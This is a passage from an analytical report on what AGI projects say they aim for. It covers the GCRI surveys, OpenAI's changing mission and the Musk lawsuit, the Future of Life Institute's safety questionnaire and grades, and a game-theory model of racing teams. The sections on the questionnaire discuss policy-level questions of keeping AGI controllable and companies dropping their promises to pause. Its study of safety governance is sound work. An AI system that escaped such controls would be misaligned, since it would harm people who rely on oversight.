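Goals that sound purely technical can have the same problem. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* criticises presenting goals as scientific when they depend on political or ethical judgments. One of its examples is OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which makes economic value the measure of intelligence. The paper argues that researchers adopt such goals partly because of incentives. It recommends setting several specific goals. If the field does need a single aim, it proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is hardly more specific than the goals most of the 38 humanitarian projects already state.

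### Different goals for different audiences

How a coder classifies a company's goals can depend heavily on the source, as with NNAISENSE, the Swiss company co-founded by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Its website, which addresses industrial customers, says the company was formed to build neural networks for inspecting and controlling industrial processes, and invites visitors to discuss "how we can automate your business". A journalist who profiled the company in 2017 described Schmidhuber as a "consummate academic" who had founded it to stop other companies from poaching researchers. According to that article, NNAISENSE chooses projects for what its machine will learn rather than for the highest fee.

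Both accounts may be accurate, since industrial contracts can pay for research. But a coder who had only the website would probably record profit as the goal, and one who had only the article would record knowledge. Baum coded both goals in 2017, while the 2020 survey kept only the intellectual one. New Sapience also describes its aims differently in different places. Its vision statement promises free necessities, while its entry in a directory of AI companies describes an AGI for businesses and consumers that the company would also license to others.

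Recruits are another important audience for published goals. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that OpenAI's launch coincided with the biggest technical conference in AI. A private email is better evidence of the founders' intentions than this timing, which could be a coincidence. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk had sued.

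The email shows that the founders expected to abandon a public position that was helping them hire, but not that their humanitarian goal was a pretence. Sutskever argued that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that this did not require sharing the science. The founders were discussing how to pursue their goal, and in private they still described the goal itself much as they did in public.

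### OpenAI's mission from 2015 onwards

OpenAI is the best case for studying how a stated goal changes, because it has restated its mission several times and has also changed its legal structure. It was announced as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release, which stated the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a return for investors. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported the same day that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

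| | 2015 announcement | 2018 charter | Website in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI will do | Advance digital intelligence | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Build AGI that "leads to a good outcome for humans" |
| Money | No need for a financial return | Expects to need substantial resources | Has a company with capped profits |
| Openness | Any advances made public | Expects to publish less, for safety and security | Releases "much of its work" |

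OpenAI set out its principles in a 2018 charter, which changed its goal in two ways. The goal went from advancing a technology to ensuring a result, a much larger task that can justify much more, including seeking very large sums of money. The charter also dropped the promise about financial return. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company to raise more funding, with a cap on investors' profits and the nonprofit as its owner.

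The original announcement on OpenAI's website has also lost the word "safely". Conn's copy says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review quoted the same words from the website the day after the launch. By June 2026, the phrase on the website ended with "as possible". It is unclear when or why it changed. The edit may have been stylistic, since the original phrase is clumsy and OpenAI was still promising "safe and beneficial AGI" elsewhere. Still, anyone who studies founding statements should use copies from the time.

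The GCRI codes capture very little of this. Both surveys code OpenAI's goal as humanitarian. The change appears under another attribute, which lists OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2017 and as both a nonprofit and a private corporation in 2020, so someone who read only the goals column would miss it. The code is correct under the survey's rules, but "humanitarian" is too broad to show changes in how a project plans to help humanity or in its other goals.

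OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board.

### What the Musk lawsuit decided

Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Sam Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

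The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. The jury was advisory, according to Michigan Public (2026), but its decision was unanimous and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

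The argument about the deadline for suing helps show how goals change. Musk had to show that the breach happened, or that he could first have known about it, no more than three years before he sued. According to Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that the suit was too late because Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk dated the breach to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, he said, OpenAI removed its caps on profit. The judge twice refused to decide the matter without a jury, because the date was a disputed question of fact.

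Even with access to witnesses and internal documents, the parties could not agree on whether OpenAI's conduct had departed from its stated goals, or in what year. When a mission changes in stages, there may never be an obvious moment to object. The first new company is defensible as a way to fund the charity, and each later change can look small compared with the one before.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Another trial between his companies and OpenAI is due in March 2027 in Fort Worth, Texas, but it won't settle the question. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), that suit accuses OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026.

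### Comparing goals with conduct

The GCRI entries record some of what projects do as well as what they say, so they allow a rough comparison.

| Project | What it says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DeepBrainz | Stresses the importance of democratising code | Has a GitHub page for its AGI project, with no code on it |
| Nigel | AGI could cure cancer or end global poverty | Offers a personal assistant and a cryptocurrency |
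| Cyc | AI "makes us humans better" | Withdrew its free version in 2017 and now requires a licence |
| Human Brain Project | Wants to help study diseases | Runs platforms for brain simulation and medical informatics |

DeepBrainz is the clearest mismatch, because publishing code would be easy and the company had said that it mattered. Nigel's mismatch is one of scale. Kimera, the Oregon company behind it, announced in 2016 that Nigel was the first AGI ready for commercial use, but others have described it as an assistant similar to Siri. A small company can sincerely hope to cure cancer one day while selling an assistant, so we can't tell from the product whether the goal is sincere.

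Cyc shows why such comparisons need care. The 2020 survey newly classifies Cyc as having a humanitarian goal, so on paper its goals became kinder at about the time it closed its source code. Closing the code is evidence against a humanitarian goal only if openness benefits humanity, which is disputed. Bostrom has argued that sharing AGI code could be dangerous, and the Human Brain Project worries that armies might misuse what it publishes. Cyc's critics and supporters could therefore both cite the decision as evidence for their view.

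Some apparent agreement between what projects say and what they do is circular. AERA, the Icelandic project, rejects military work and is coded as having no military connections, but the evidence for that code is the project's own rejection. A proper test needs a record of conduct from a source other than the project's statements, such as a funder's list of grants.

### The dispute over transhumanist motives

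Five projects, 7% of the list, stated transhumanist goals in 2020. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that such ideas are much more influential than that. They say that transhumanism and several related ideologies motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that these ideologies are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* cites their work as part of a wider dispute about the motives and values behind claims about AGI.

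The survey's rules lead to some undercounting. OpenCog and Omega are coded as having unspecified goals, despite their leaders' cosmist or transhumanist sympathies. SingularityNET, which shares OpenCog's leader, has the transhumanist code because its own publications mention robots and sentient beings. According to the entry for Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions, its emphasis on sentient beings suggests transhumanism, yet the project lacks the code.

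Adding OpenCog, Omega and Fairy Tale gives eight projects, or 11%. A very generous coder might also include Sanctuary AI (which aims to build synthetic humans), NiHa ("redefining humanity"), Nigel (supposed to transform what it means to be human), and AIBrain and Cyc (which aim to extend human intelligence). That makes 13, or 18%. Even then, more than four fifths of the projects show no sign of transhumanism in the evidence Fitzgerald and colleagues cite.

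This doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, whose argument is about where the ambition to build AGI came from and who promotes it. A few founders and funders could shape the field even if most small projects had never heard of them. "Humanity" is also ambiguous. Someone who hopes that people will merge with machines or have digital descendants can honestly promise to benefit humanity and mean something most readers would not expect.

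But there are good replies to the strong version of the claim. A leader's beliefs don't determine a project's purpose, just as an engineer's religion doesn't make a bridge a religious project. Money and scientific curiosity are sufficient reasons to build AGI, and the survey contains plenty of evidence of both. People can also hold an idea today without sharing the aims of the ugly tradition it came from. And if a transhumanist statement counts as evidence of the ideology while a humanitarian one counts as a disguise for it, no published statement could count against the theory. Evidence about decisions would settle the dispute better, for instance whether projects with transhumanist leaders accept risks to existing people that other projects refuse.

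Five is therefore probably an undercount of transhumanist projects, but the survey doesn't support the idea that most AGI projects are transhumanist. A count of public statements can't show whether the largest laboratories are transhumanist, and those are where the ideas of a few people matter most.

### Why stated goals still matter

A published goal can affect a project even if its leaders chose it only to make a good impression. It may attract employees who believe in it and who resist when the leaders want to do something else. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention employee-led governance as one way of influencing companies that work on AGI, and employees can try to hold their managers to a published mission. Specific promises are the most useful for this because breaches are easier to notice. In 2018, for example, DeepMind researchers pledged not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and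 it would be fairly obvious if one of them started to.

Some goals also have legal force. The Human Brain Project's European funding requires it to stick to civil purposes, so its position on military work doesn't depend on good intentions. Vicarious's legal form allowed its directors to put social benefit before profit but didn't require them to. OpenAI's charitable purpose had enough legal force for Musk, a donor, to get a jury trial over it. He lost because he sued too late, and a donor who sued promptly might get a ruling on the mission itself.

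These protections are strongest for large organisations with lawyers, donors and staff. Many of the 72 projects have none of these. If the sole developer of a GitHub project drops a promise to improve everyone's life, nobody else is in a position to object.

### Interviews, filings and internal records

Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest interviews as the next step. These would help most with omission and vagueness. An interviewer could ask the 18 projects with unspecified goals what their AGI is for, and could ask the humanitarian ones to choose between aims that conflict, such as raising prosperity and keeping people in work. Interviews would help much less with deliberate image-making, because projects can manage their image in an interview too.

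Legal filings are better evidence of a project's goals than its mission page, since lying in them can be an offence. A company's founding documents show whether its purpose binds the directors and who can change it. American nonprofits must also describe their mission in a tax return every year, which creates a dated record that nobody can quietly edit afterwards. Filings to investors have the opposite bias from a mission page, because companies must use them to explain how they might make or lose money.

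Internal records come closest to showing why people made a decision, but outsiders usually see them only during lawsuits, when each side publishes what helps its case. OpenAI released the 2016 email because it showed Musk agreeing to less openness. Records of what a project turned down would be more useful than most emails. For example, NNAISENSE's reported policy of choosing work for what its machine will learn should sometimes have led it to refuse a better-paid contract, and its files would show whether it did.

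## Lists and questionnaires since 2020

No survey of the same scope appears to have followed the one in 2020. Several years later, introductions to AGI for general readers still cited its total of 72 projects, usually with the correct date, but alongside the names of companies, such as Anthropic, that did not exist when Fitzgerald and colleagues collected their data. *AGI Projects Survey* (2025) is one open-source project's list of emerging work, not a successor to the 2020 survey, and it begins with OpenCog and SingularityNET, which GCRI had already covered. Since 2020 there have been only partial lists and a questionnaire that a nonprofit sends to some of the largest developers, so the present number of AGI projects is unknown.

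### Lists that count different things

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. In *Who's Involved?*, its executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, lists nine companies. He writes that all nine have explicitly stated, either in public or in reply to the institute's questionnaire, that they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence. The list is undated, but the models named beside the companies, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggest that it is from early 2025.

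The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies on safety, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine. Its staff chose them mainly by checking a public leaderboard of released models on 11 April 2026 and considering which companies were still investing in the most advanced systems. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no model in the leaderboard's top ten that day, but they kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. DeepSeek released a new model after the cut-off.

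Pei Wang's online introduction to AGI, updated in February 2026, lists 13 projects. Wang chose projects that are clearly aimed at AGI, are still very active and have published plenty of technical detail. Wang groups large language models under one entry, ChatGPT, because he considers them similar enough at this level of description. The other 12 are mostly academic systems such as ACT-R, Soar and Wang's own NARS.

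| List | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020 | 72 | Active projects of any size, with a stricter rule for deep learning |
| Aguirre, about early 2025 | 9 | Companies said to have declared that they want AGI or superintelligence |
| Wang, February 2026 | 13 | Well-documented research projects, with all language models as one |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 | Companies with highly capable released models, from three continents |

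Commercial directories of AGI companies differ even more, with vendors reporting totals from six to over 500. These totals mean little without the rules for which companies are counted, and the larger one is not evidence of growth since 2020.

The two lists of nine have eight companies in common. Aguirre's also includes Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, and the institute's includes the French company Mistral. Wang's list overlaps with them only through ChatGPT. Replacing that one entry with all ten companies would increase Wang's list from 13 entries to 22 without any change in the field.

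The lists also differ in how much they overlap with GCRI's. Only three of Aguirre's nine companies (OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, then called Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list, but 11 of Wang's 13 entries were on it, counting ChatGPT as OpenAI. The other two are SNePS and MicroPsi, which Fitzgerald and colleagues had found inactive by 2020. Wang may know of newer work on them, or may apply the rule about activity loosely. Wang's description of ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's 2023 announcement of GPT-4, so the date of the list's last update doesn't show that every entry is current.

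### Present developers under the 2020 rules

The 2020 survey included a project that worked only on deep learning if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. Most of today's large developers easily meet that condition. The quotations below come from Aguirre's list, except OpenAI's, which comes from its answers to the institute in 2026. The last column shows how a coder using the GCRI categories could classify each goal from the quotation alone.

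| Company | What it or its leader has said | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Humanitarian |
| Meta | Wants to "build general intelligence" and share it "so everyone can benefit" | Humanitarian |
| xAI | Wants "a good AGI", for the purpose of "trying to understand the universe" | Intellectualist |
| DeepSeek | Wants to "explore the essence of AGI" | Intellectualist |
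| Google DeepMind | Agreed with Google to keep "pushing forward research into general AI" | Unspecified |
| Alibaba | Expects its methods to "propel us closer to achieving AGI" | Unspecified |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | Reportedly sees video generation as a pathway to AGI | Unspecified |
| Safe Superintelligence | Has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Unspecified |
| Anthropic | Expects "powerful AI" as early as 2026 | Unspecified |

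Only two of the nine statements are clearly humanitarian, a much smaller share than the 53% that Fitzgerald and colleagues found. Aguirre chose the quotations to show that the companies want to build AGI, and most of them don't address its purpose, so the smaller share doesn't show that developers care less about humanity than they did. For example, GCRI coded DeepMind as humanitarian in 2020 based on statements other than the one Aguirre quotes. A proper comparison would require reading each company's publications as widely as GCRI did.

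All nine statements come from companies, but none mentions making money. Only three projects stated a profit goal in 2020, so it still seems rare for projects to state one.

The wording can also change between sources. Aguirre reports that OpenAI had changed its mission to building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone, but in 2026 OpenAI gave the institute the older version, which was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. A coder would classify both as humanitarian. Zhipu's statement is weaker evidence than the others because it is a newspaper's description of the company's plans. Zhipu has since answered a question about the AGI it is trying to build, which supports including the company.

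Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify. It explicitly aims for superintelligence, but the survey's rule for deep learning projects mentions only AGI. This is probably just loose drafting, since any real superintelligence would also have general intelligence, and the survey's rule for other projects accepts work towards superintelligence. A bigger obstacle is that projects must show some AGI work, and Aguirre names a model for every company except this one. GCRI applied that requirement unevenly in 2020. The start-up's well-known leader would probably get it onto the list, but the written rules don't mention reputation.

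### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". Aguirre considers this equivalent to what many people mean by AGI, but acknowledges that Amodei "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it". On the evidence Aguirre gives, Anthropic therefore doesn't meet the stated condition of his own list.

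The company would also fail the 2020 rule if the rule were applied as strictly as it was to Google Brain, because a forecast that powerful AI will arrive is not a declaration of intent. That would exclude a company that the Future of Life Institute ranks first for safety and describes as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence.

There are two arguments for including Anthropic anyway. First, the GCRI survey was flexible about wording in other cases, such as Microsoft Research AI. Second, in 2026 the institute asked companies whether they had a plan to keep "the AGI you're trying to build" controllable, safe and beneficial, and Anthropic answered that it did.

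That answer is the best evidence because it comes from the company itself, but it isn't a free statement of purpose. The question assumes that the company is trying to build AGI, and none of the possible answers allows it to disagree. A company that objected could have skipped the question or used the comment box at the end, but Anthropic may have decided that the word was not worth an argument. Even so, a sensible coder would include Anthropic and note that the decision is based on what the company is building, not on what the company calls it.

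As this case shows, a company can now decide whether it is counted by choosing its words. This weakness in the rule was less visible in 2020, when developers who wanted AGI tended to say so.

### Searching for a word that developers avoid

Aguirre's nine entries can serve as a small test of keyword searching. A search for "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" in the companies' quoted statements would find six of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It would miss Meta, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic. Adding "general intelligence" would find Meta, and adding "superintelligence" would find Safe Superintelligence.

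Anthropic would still be missing. A search for "powerful AI" would find it, but would also return many pages that merely describe AI as powerful. Searches using the usual AGI keyword still return many projects that aren't AGI, as they did on GitHub in 2020, and now miss some of the developers most likely to build it.

Company names change as well. The institute's index lists one company as Zhipu in summer 2025 and as Z.ai from the end of that year. Someone who didn't know about the change could miss one of the records or count the company twice.

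Meta, which earlier aimed to build general intelligence and release it openly, now uses the term "superintelligence". In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Personal Superintelligence", which the Future of Life Institute quotes in its index for late 2025. He promises to empower people as much as possible, but also to be "careful" about what Meta open sources. Someone coding the projects' goals would probably label both versions humanitarian, so the goals column would not show that Meta has become more cautious about openness.

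The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters to some developers, and treating the two terms as synonyms would lose it, although it would solve the search problem. In October 2025 a broad group of politicians, scientists and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the call, as did fifteen staff members at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders did. A company can consistently want AGI and oppose superintelligence for now, and Z.ai may hold that position. The institute describes the companies it assesses as aiming for "AGI/superintelligence", which does not allow for that position.

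"AGI" also covers more than one target. An April 2025 paper by Google DeepMind's safety team used the term for systems at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, a far more demanding standard than GCRI's definition. Wang notes that some researchers think AGI already exists, and on a loose enough definition they have a point. With a definition that loose, a survey of projects "working to build AGI" would have to count everyone who makes a general-purpose language model, or specify how much more capable the intended system must be.

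A future survey could search for descriptions of what developers want their systems to do, and separately record the terms they use. Starting from a leaderboard, as the institute does, avoids relying on those terms, but it would miss any company that has released nothing and nearly all of Wang's list.

### What the questionnaire asks

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index in November 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. For each edition, it collects public documents, sends the companies a questionnaire, and gives the results to a panel of outside experts, who grade the companies. The seven panellists in 2026 included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

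The institute emailed the 2026 questionnaire on 20 April. It has 34 questions:

- Sixteen cover whistleblowing, such as which concerns a company's policy covers and whether it protects former employees.
- Six cover tests by outsiders before a model's release. For example, the institute asks how long the testers had access and whether they could publish what they found.
- Three cover the use of new models inside the company.
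- Nine cover safety teams, emergency plans and the company's safety framework, meaning its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

Most questions are multiple choice with room for comments. Companies may skip any question, and the institute tells them that it will publish their answers in full. Of the 34 questions, only the one about keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial mentions AGI as something the company is building, and none covers what the AGI is for. The questionnaire is about how companies manage risk, so it can't replace GCRI's work on goals.

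A questionnaire can, however, reveal things that a survey of public sources would miss. At the end of 2025, Z.ai told the institute that it did not yet have an explicit strategy for existential risk from AGI but was developing one. In 2026 it said that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was moving fast and solutions were uncertain. Nobody outside the company can check whether the plan is good or how detailed it is.

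The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The companies also know that a panel will grade them partly on their answers, which gives them a reason to present themselves well. OpenAI's reply to the AGI question looks more like a press release than an answer to a researcher. It begins with the company's mission statement, then describes a blog, a reorganisation and its foundation's spending plans.

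The individual company responses are a more reliable source for the answers than the report's combined table, which contains at least one apparent copying error. The table gives the same explanation of last-minute changes to "3.1 Pro", a Google model, under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another part of the report gives the number of questions as 35.

### Stated aims against safety plans

All four companies that answered the question about a plan for AGI said they had one. OpenAI and Meta said their plans were public. Z.ai and Anthropic chose the option for internal plans, though Anthropic also linked to its compliance framework, which the institute quoted. Google DeepMind returned the questionnaire but appears to have left this question blank.

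The institute's researchers nevertheless found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control at any of the nine companies. They noted research and regular planning updates at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some early engagement with the subject at Meta, and no public strategy at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Results were similar in the previous edition, for which Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) reported only Ds and Fs.

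The companies and the institute disagree sharply, mostly because they mean different things by a plan. OpenAI pointed to a page on how it thinks about safety. The institute expects criteria for halting development, protection against theft by hostile states, arrangements for governing society once AGI exists, and a detailed research agenda that is "highly likely to solve" the problem of control. It also looks for numerical limits on the chance that control will fail. Nobody has solved these problems, so a company could work hard on them and still fall short of the institute's standard.

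GCRI's safety codes are much easier to meet, since any dedicated effort counts as active. The institute counts 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, so all three would clearly be active. A developer can be active under GCRI's code and still get a D from the panel, because the code records whether the developer works on the problem, while the panel judged whether that work is adequate for what the developer says it is building. For a company that expects AGI within a few years, whether the work is adequate is the more important question, but the answer also depends more on the graders' views.

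These views are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises developers who release their models for others to adapt. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models help prevent a few companies from deciding for everyone what is safe. This objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain the F for existential safety, because a company that releases its models openly can still publish a strategy for controlling very capable ones.

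The institute's best evidence about stated aims is how companies' promises to pause have changed. In its first safety framework, Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold" development or deployment in some circumstances. In the second, it said only that a response "may involve" doing so, and in the third it dropped the promise. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay under conditions that depend partly on its competitors. Meta's framework used to require the company to stop at the most dangerous level of capability, but now allows it to continue with safeguards.

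The Future of Life Institute presents these changes as a retreat by the whole industry, and a comparison of the texts supports that. But only Anthropic's and Meta's changes, which are from 2026, came between the last two editions of the institute's index. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025 and the third version of Google DeepMind's from September 2025. The December 2025 index discussed both frameworks and still credited the companies with commitments to pause. The institute seems to have read these older documents more critically for the next edition.

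The panel concludes more broadly that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from the companies' commercial behavior and the laws they support. This makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### The companies that did not answer

The questionnaire's results depend on who returns it, a problem that the GCRI surveys did not have.

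| Edition | Companies assessed | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | xAI, Zhipu | 33% |
| July 2025 | 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu | 43% |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 63% |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 56% |

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that there was little or no interest in taking part at first and that the rise in participation "shows that they care". Participation did rise through 2025. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) called that year's participation a win for transparency. In 2026 the number of companies that answered did not rise, because Meta replied for the first time but xAI stopped. The percentage that answered fell because the institute added Mistral,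 which didn't answer.

Z.ai is the only company that has answered every time. DeepSeek and Alibaba have never answered. Z.ai is also Chinese, so being in China evidently does not by itself prevent a company from replying.

In 2026 the five companies that answered had the five highest overall grades. On the institute's scale, where a C is 2.0, they averaged 1.83, and the four that did not answer averaged 0.58. Some of this gap is circular, because answering the questionnaire is one of the 37 things the panel grades and the answers supply evidence for others. But the gap is about as large for current harms, a category based mainly on benchmark tests and public incidents, where the averages are 1.82 and 0.60. The companies that did not answer therefore seem to be weaker by the panel's standards, so judging the industry from the questionnaire alone would give too favourable a picture.

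The reasons for not answering are less clear. A company may have little to report, be short of staff, distrust the institute, or have lawyers who advise against putting things in writing. xAI's grade fell in the same edition in which it stopped answering, but either could have caused the other, or a loss of interest in safety could have caused both.

Skipped questions add to the uncertainty. The four companies that said they had a plan for AGI are 100% of those that answered that question, 80% of those that returned the questionnaire and 44% of all nine. The true figure for the nine could be anywhere from 44% to 100%, depending on how many of the others had a plan. GCRI's range for humanitarian goals was narrower, at 53% to 78%, because GCRI could look for evidence on every project without waiting for a reply.

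The questionnaire covers only nine large companies, not university groups or the one-person projects that made up much of the 2020 list. A questionnaire for them would have to be much shorter, because some questions, such as those about whistleblowing policies, don't apply to a developer working alone.

### Which findings from 2020 are out of date

In 2020 it was unclear whether AGI work had begun to bring in short-term profits. It can now clearly produce things people will buy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to the models they describe as steps towards more capable systems, and Axios quotes Mistral on how businesses adapt its models for their own use. But developing the models is very expensive, so these sales may not be profitable, and the 2020 suggestion that profits explain the growth in corporate projects remains open.

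The old size bands are also obsolete. GCRI's top band began at 50 full-time staff, and Z.ai's safety team alone, with more than ten technical staff, would have counted as a small-medium project. Spending has changed even more. The Human Brain Project's $1 billion over ten years stood out in 2020. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed to invest at least $1 billion within a year, as the first part of a planned $25 billion for health and for making society resilient to AI. The $25 billion is only what OpenAI's nonprofit plans to give away. A new survey would need several more bands at the top to separate companies of very different sizes.

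China led five of the 72 projects in 2020, or 7%. It has three of the nine companies on Aguirre's list and three of the nine in the index. These shares aren't comparable, because the later lists leave out small projects and the institute deliberately includes companies from different continents. The names are better evidence of change, since none of the three companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, was on the 2020 list. Even with three Chinese companies, a list limited to well-known chatbots could underestimate China's work on AGI, because it misses work like the brain research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CSET's research on Chinese approaches other than language models is a useful supplement.

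The finding on military connections has changed the most. In 2020 only nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military connections, and most of those were university groups with research grants. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral also seek defence partnerships. GCRI counts any identifiable connection, so at least six of the nine companies would probably now be listed as having one. The United States accuses the three Chinese companies of supporting China's armed forces, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

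These connections are also closer to combat than a grant for basic research. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Yet press reports have linked its technology to an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, and that a human had made the final decision. A "yes" in the military column would cover both this case and a paper that acknowledges funding from the Office of Naval Research. Any new survey should at least separate research funding from operational use.

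The 2020 survey recorded governments mainly as funders, and as the owners of three projects. Governments now also test models and can stop their release. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before it came out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model. These actions would not change either company's institution type in GCRI's survey, since both are still private.

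There is little new evidence about the smaller projects. Wang's list suggests that about ten of the older academic and independent systems are still active. It also quotes OpenCog's long-term goal as the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI". That goal might now be coded as humanitarian instead of "unspecified", the code OpenCog received in 2020. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the other small companies and GitHub projects were still active after ChatGPT's release, or how many have started since.

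## What the counts and goals imply about racing and cooperation

GCRI counted AGI projects partly because AGI might be more dangerous if more teams compete to build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had presented a mathematical model in which teams can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, and extra teams usually increase the danger.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also cite research on collective action, meaning situations in which a group does best if everyone cooperates but each member has a reason not to. Small groups often do better when members have to watch each other, as in keeping a secret. Large groups can do better when the task needs more resources, as in raising money for a fixed project. AGI safety is more like keeping a secret, since one careless team could cause a disaster for everyone. Robert de Neufville and Baum later reviewed this research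 in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), explaining that safe AI requires collective action because the outcome depends on the efforts of many actors.

### How the race model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

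A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

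- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ set to 1, the results are:

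| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams cut safety to compensate. The risk is also 67% if all capabilities are public, because a leader with a close rival also cuts safety. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capabilities and 42% if all capabilities are public.

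*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter) describes this result as a warning about sharing information. This description is too broad, because the model covers only knowledge of the teams' capabilities. It cannot represent teams sharing methods for making AI safe, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies to reduce enmity.

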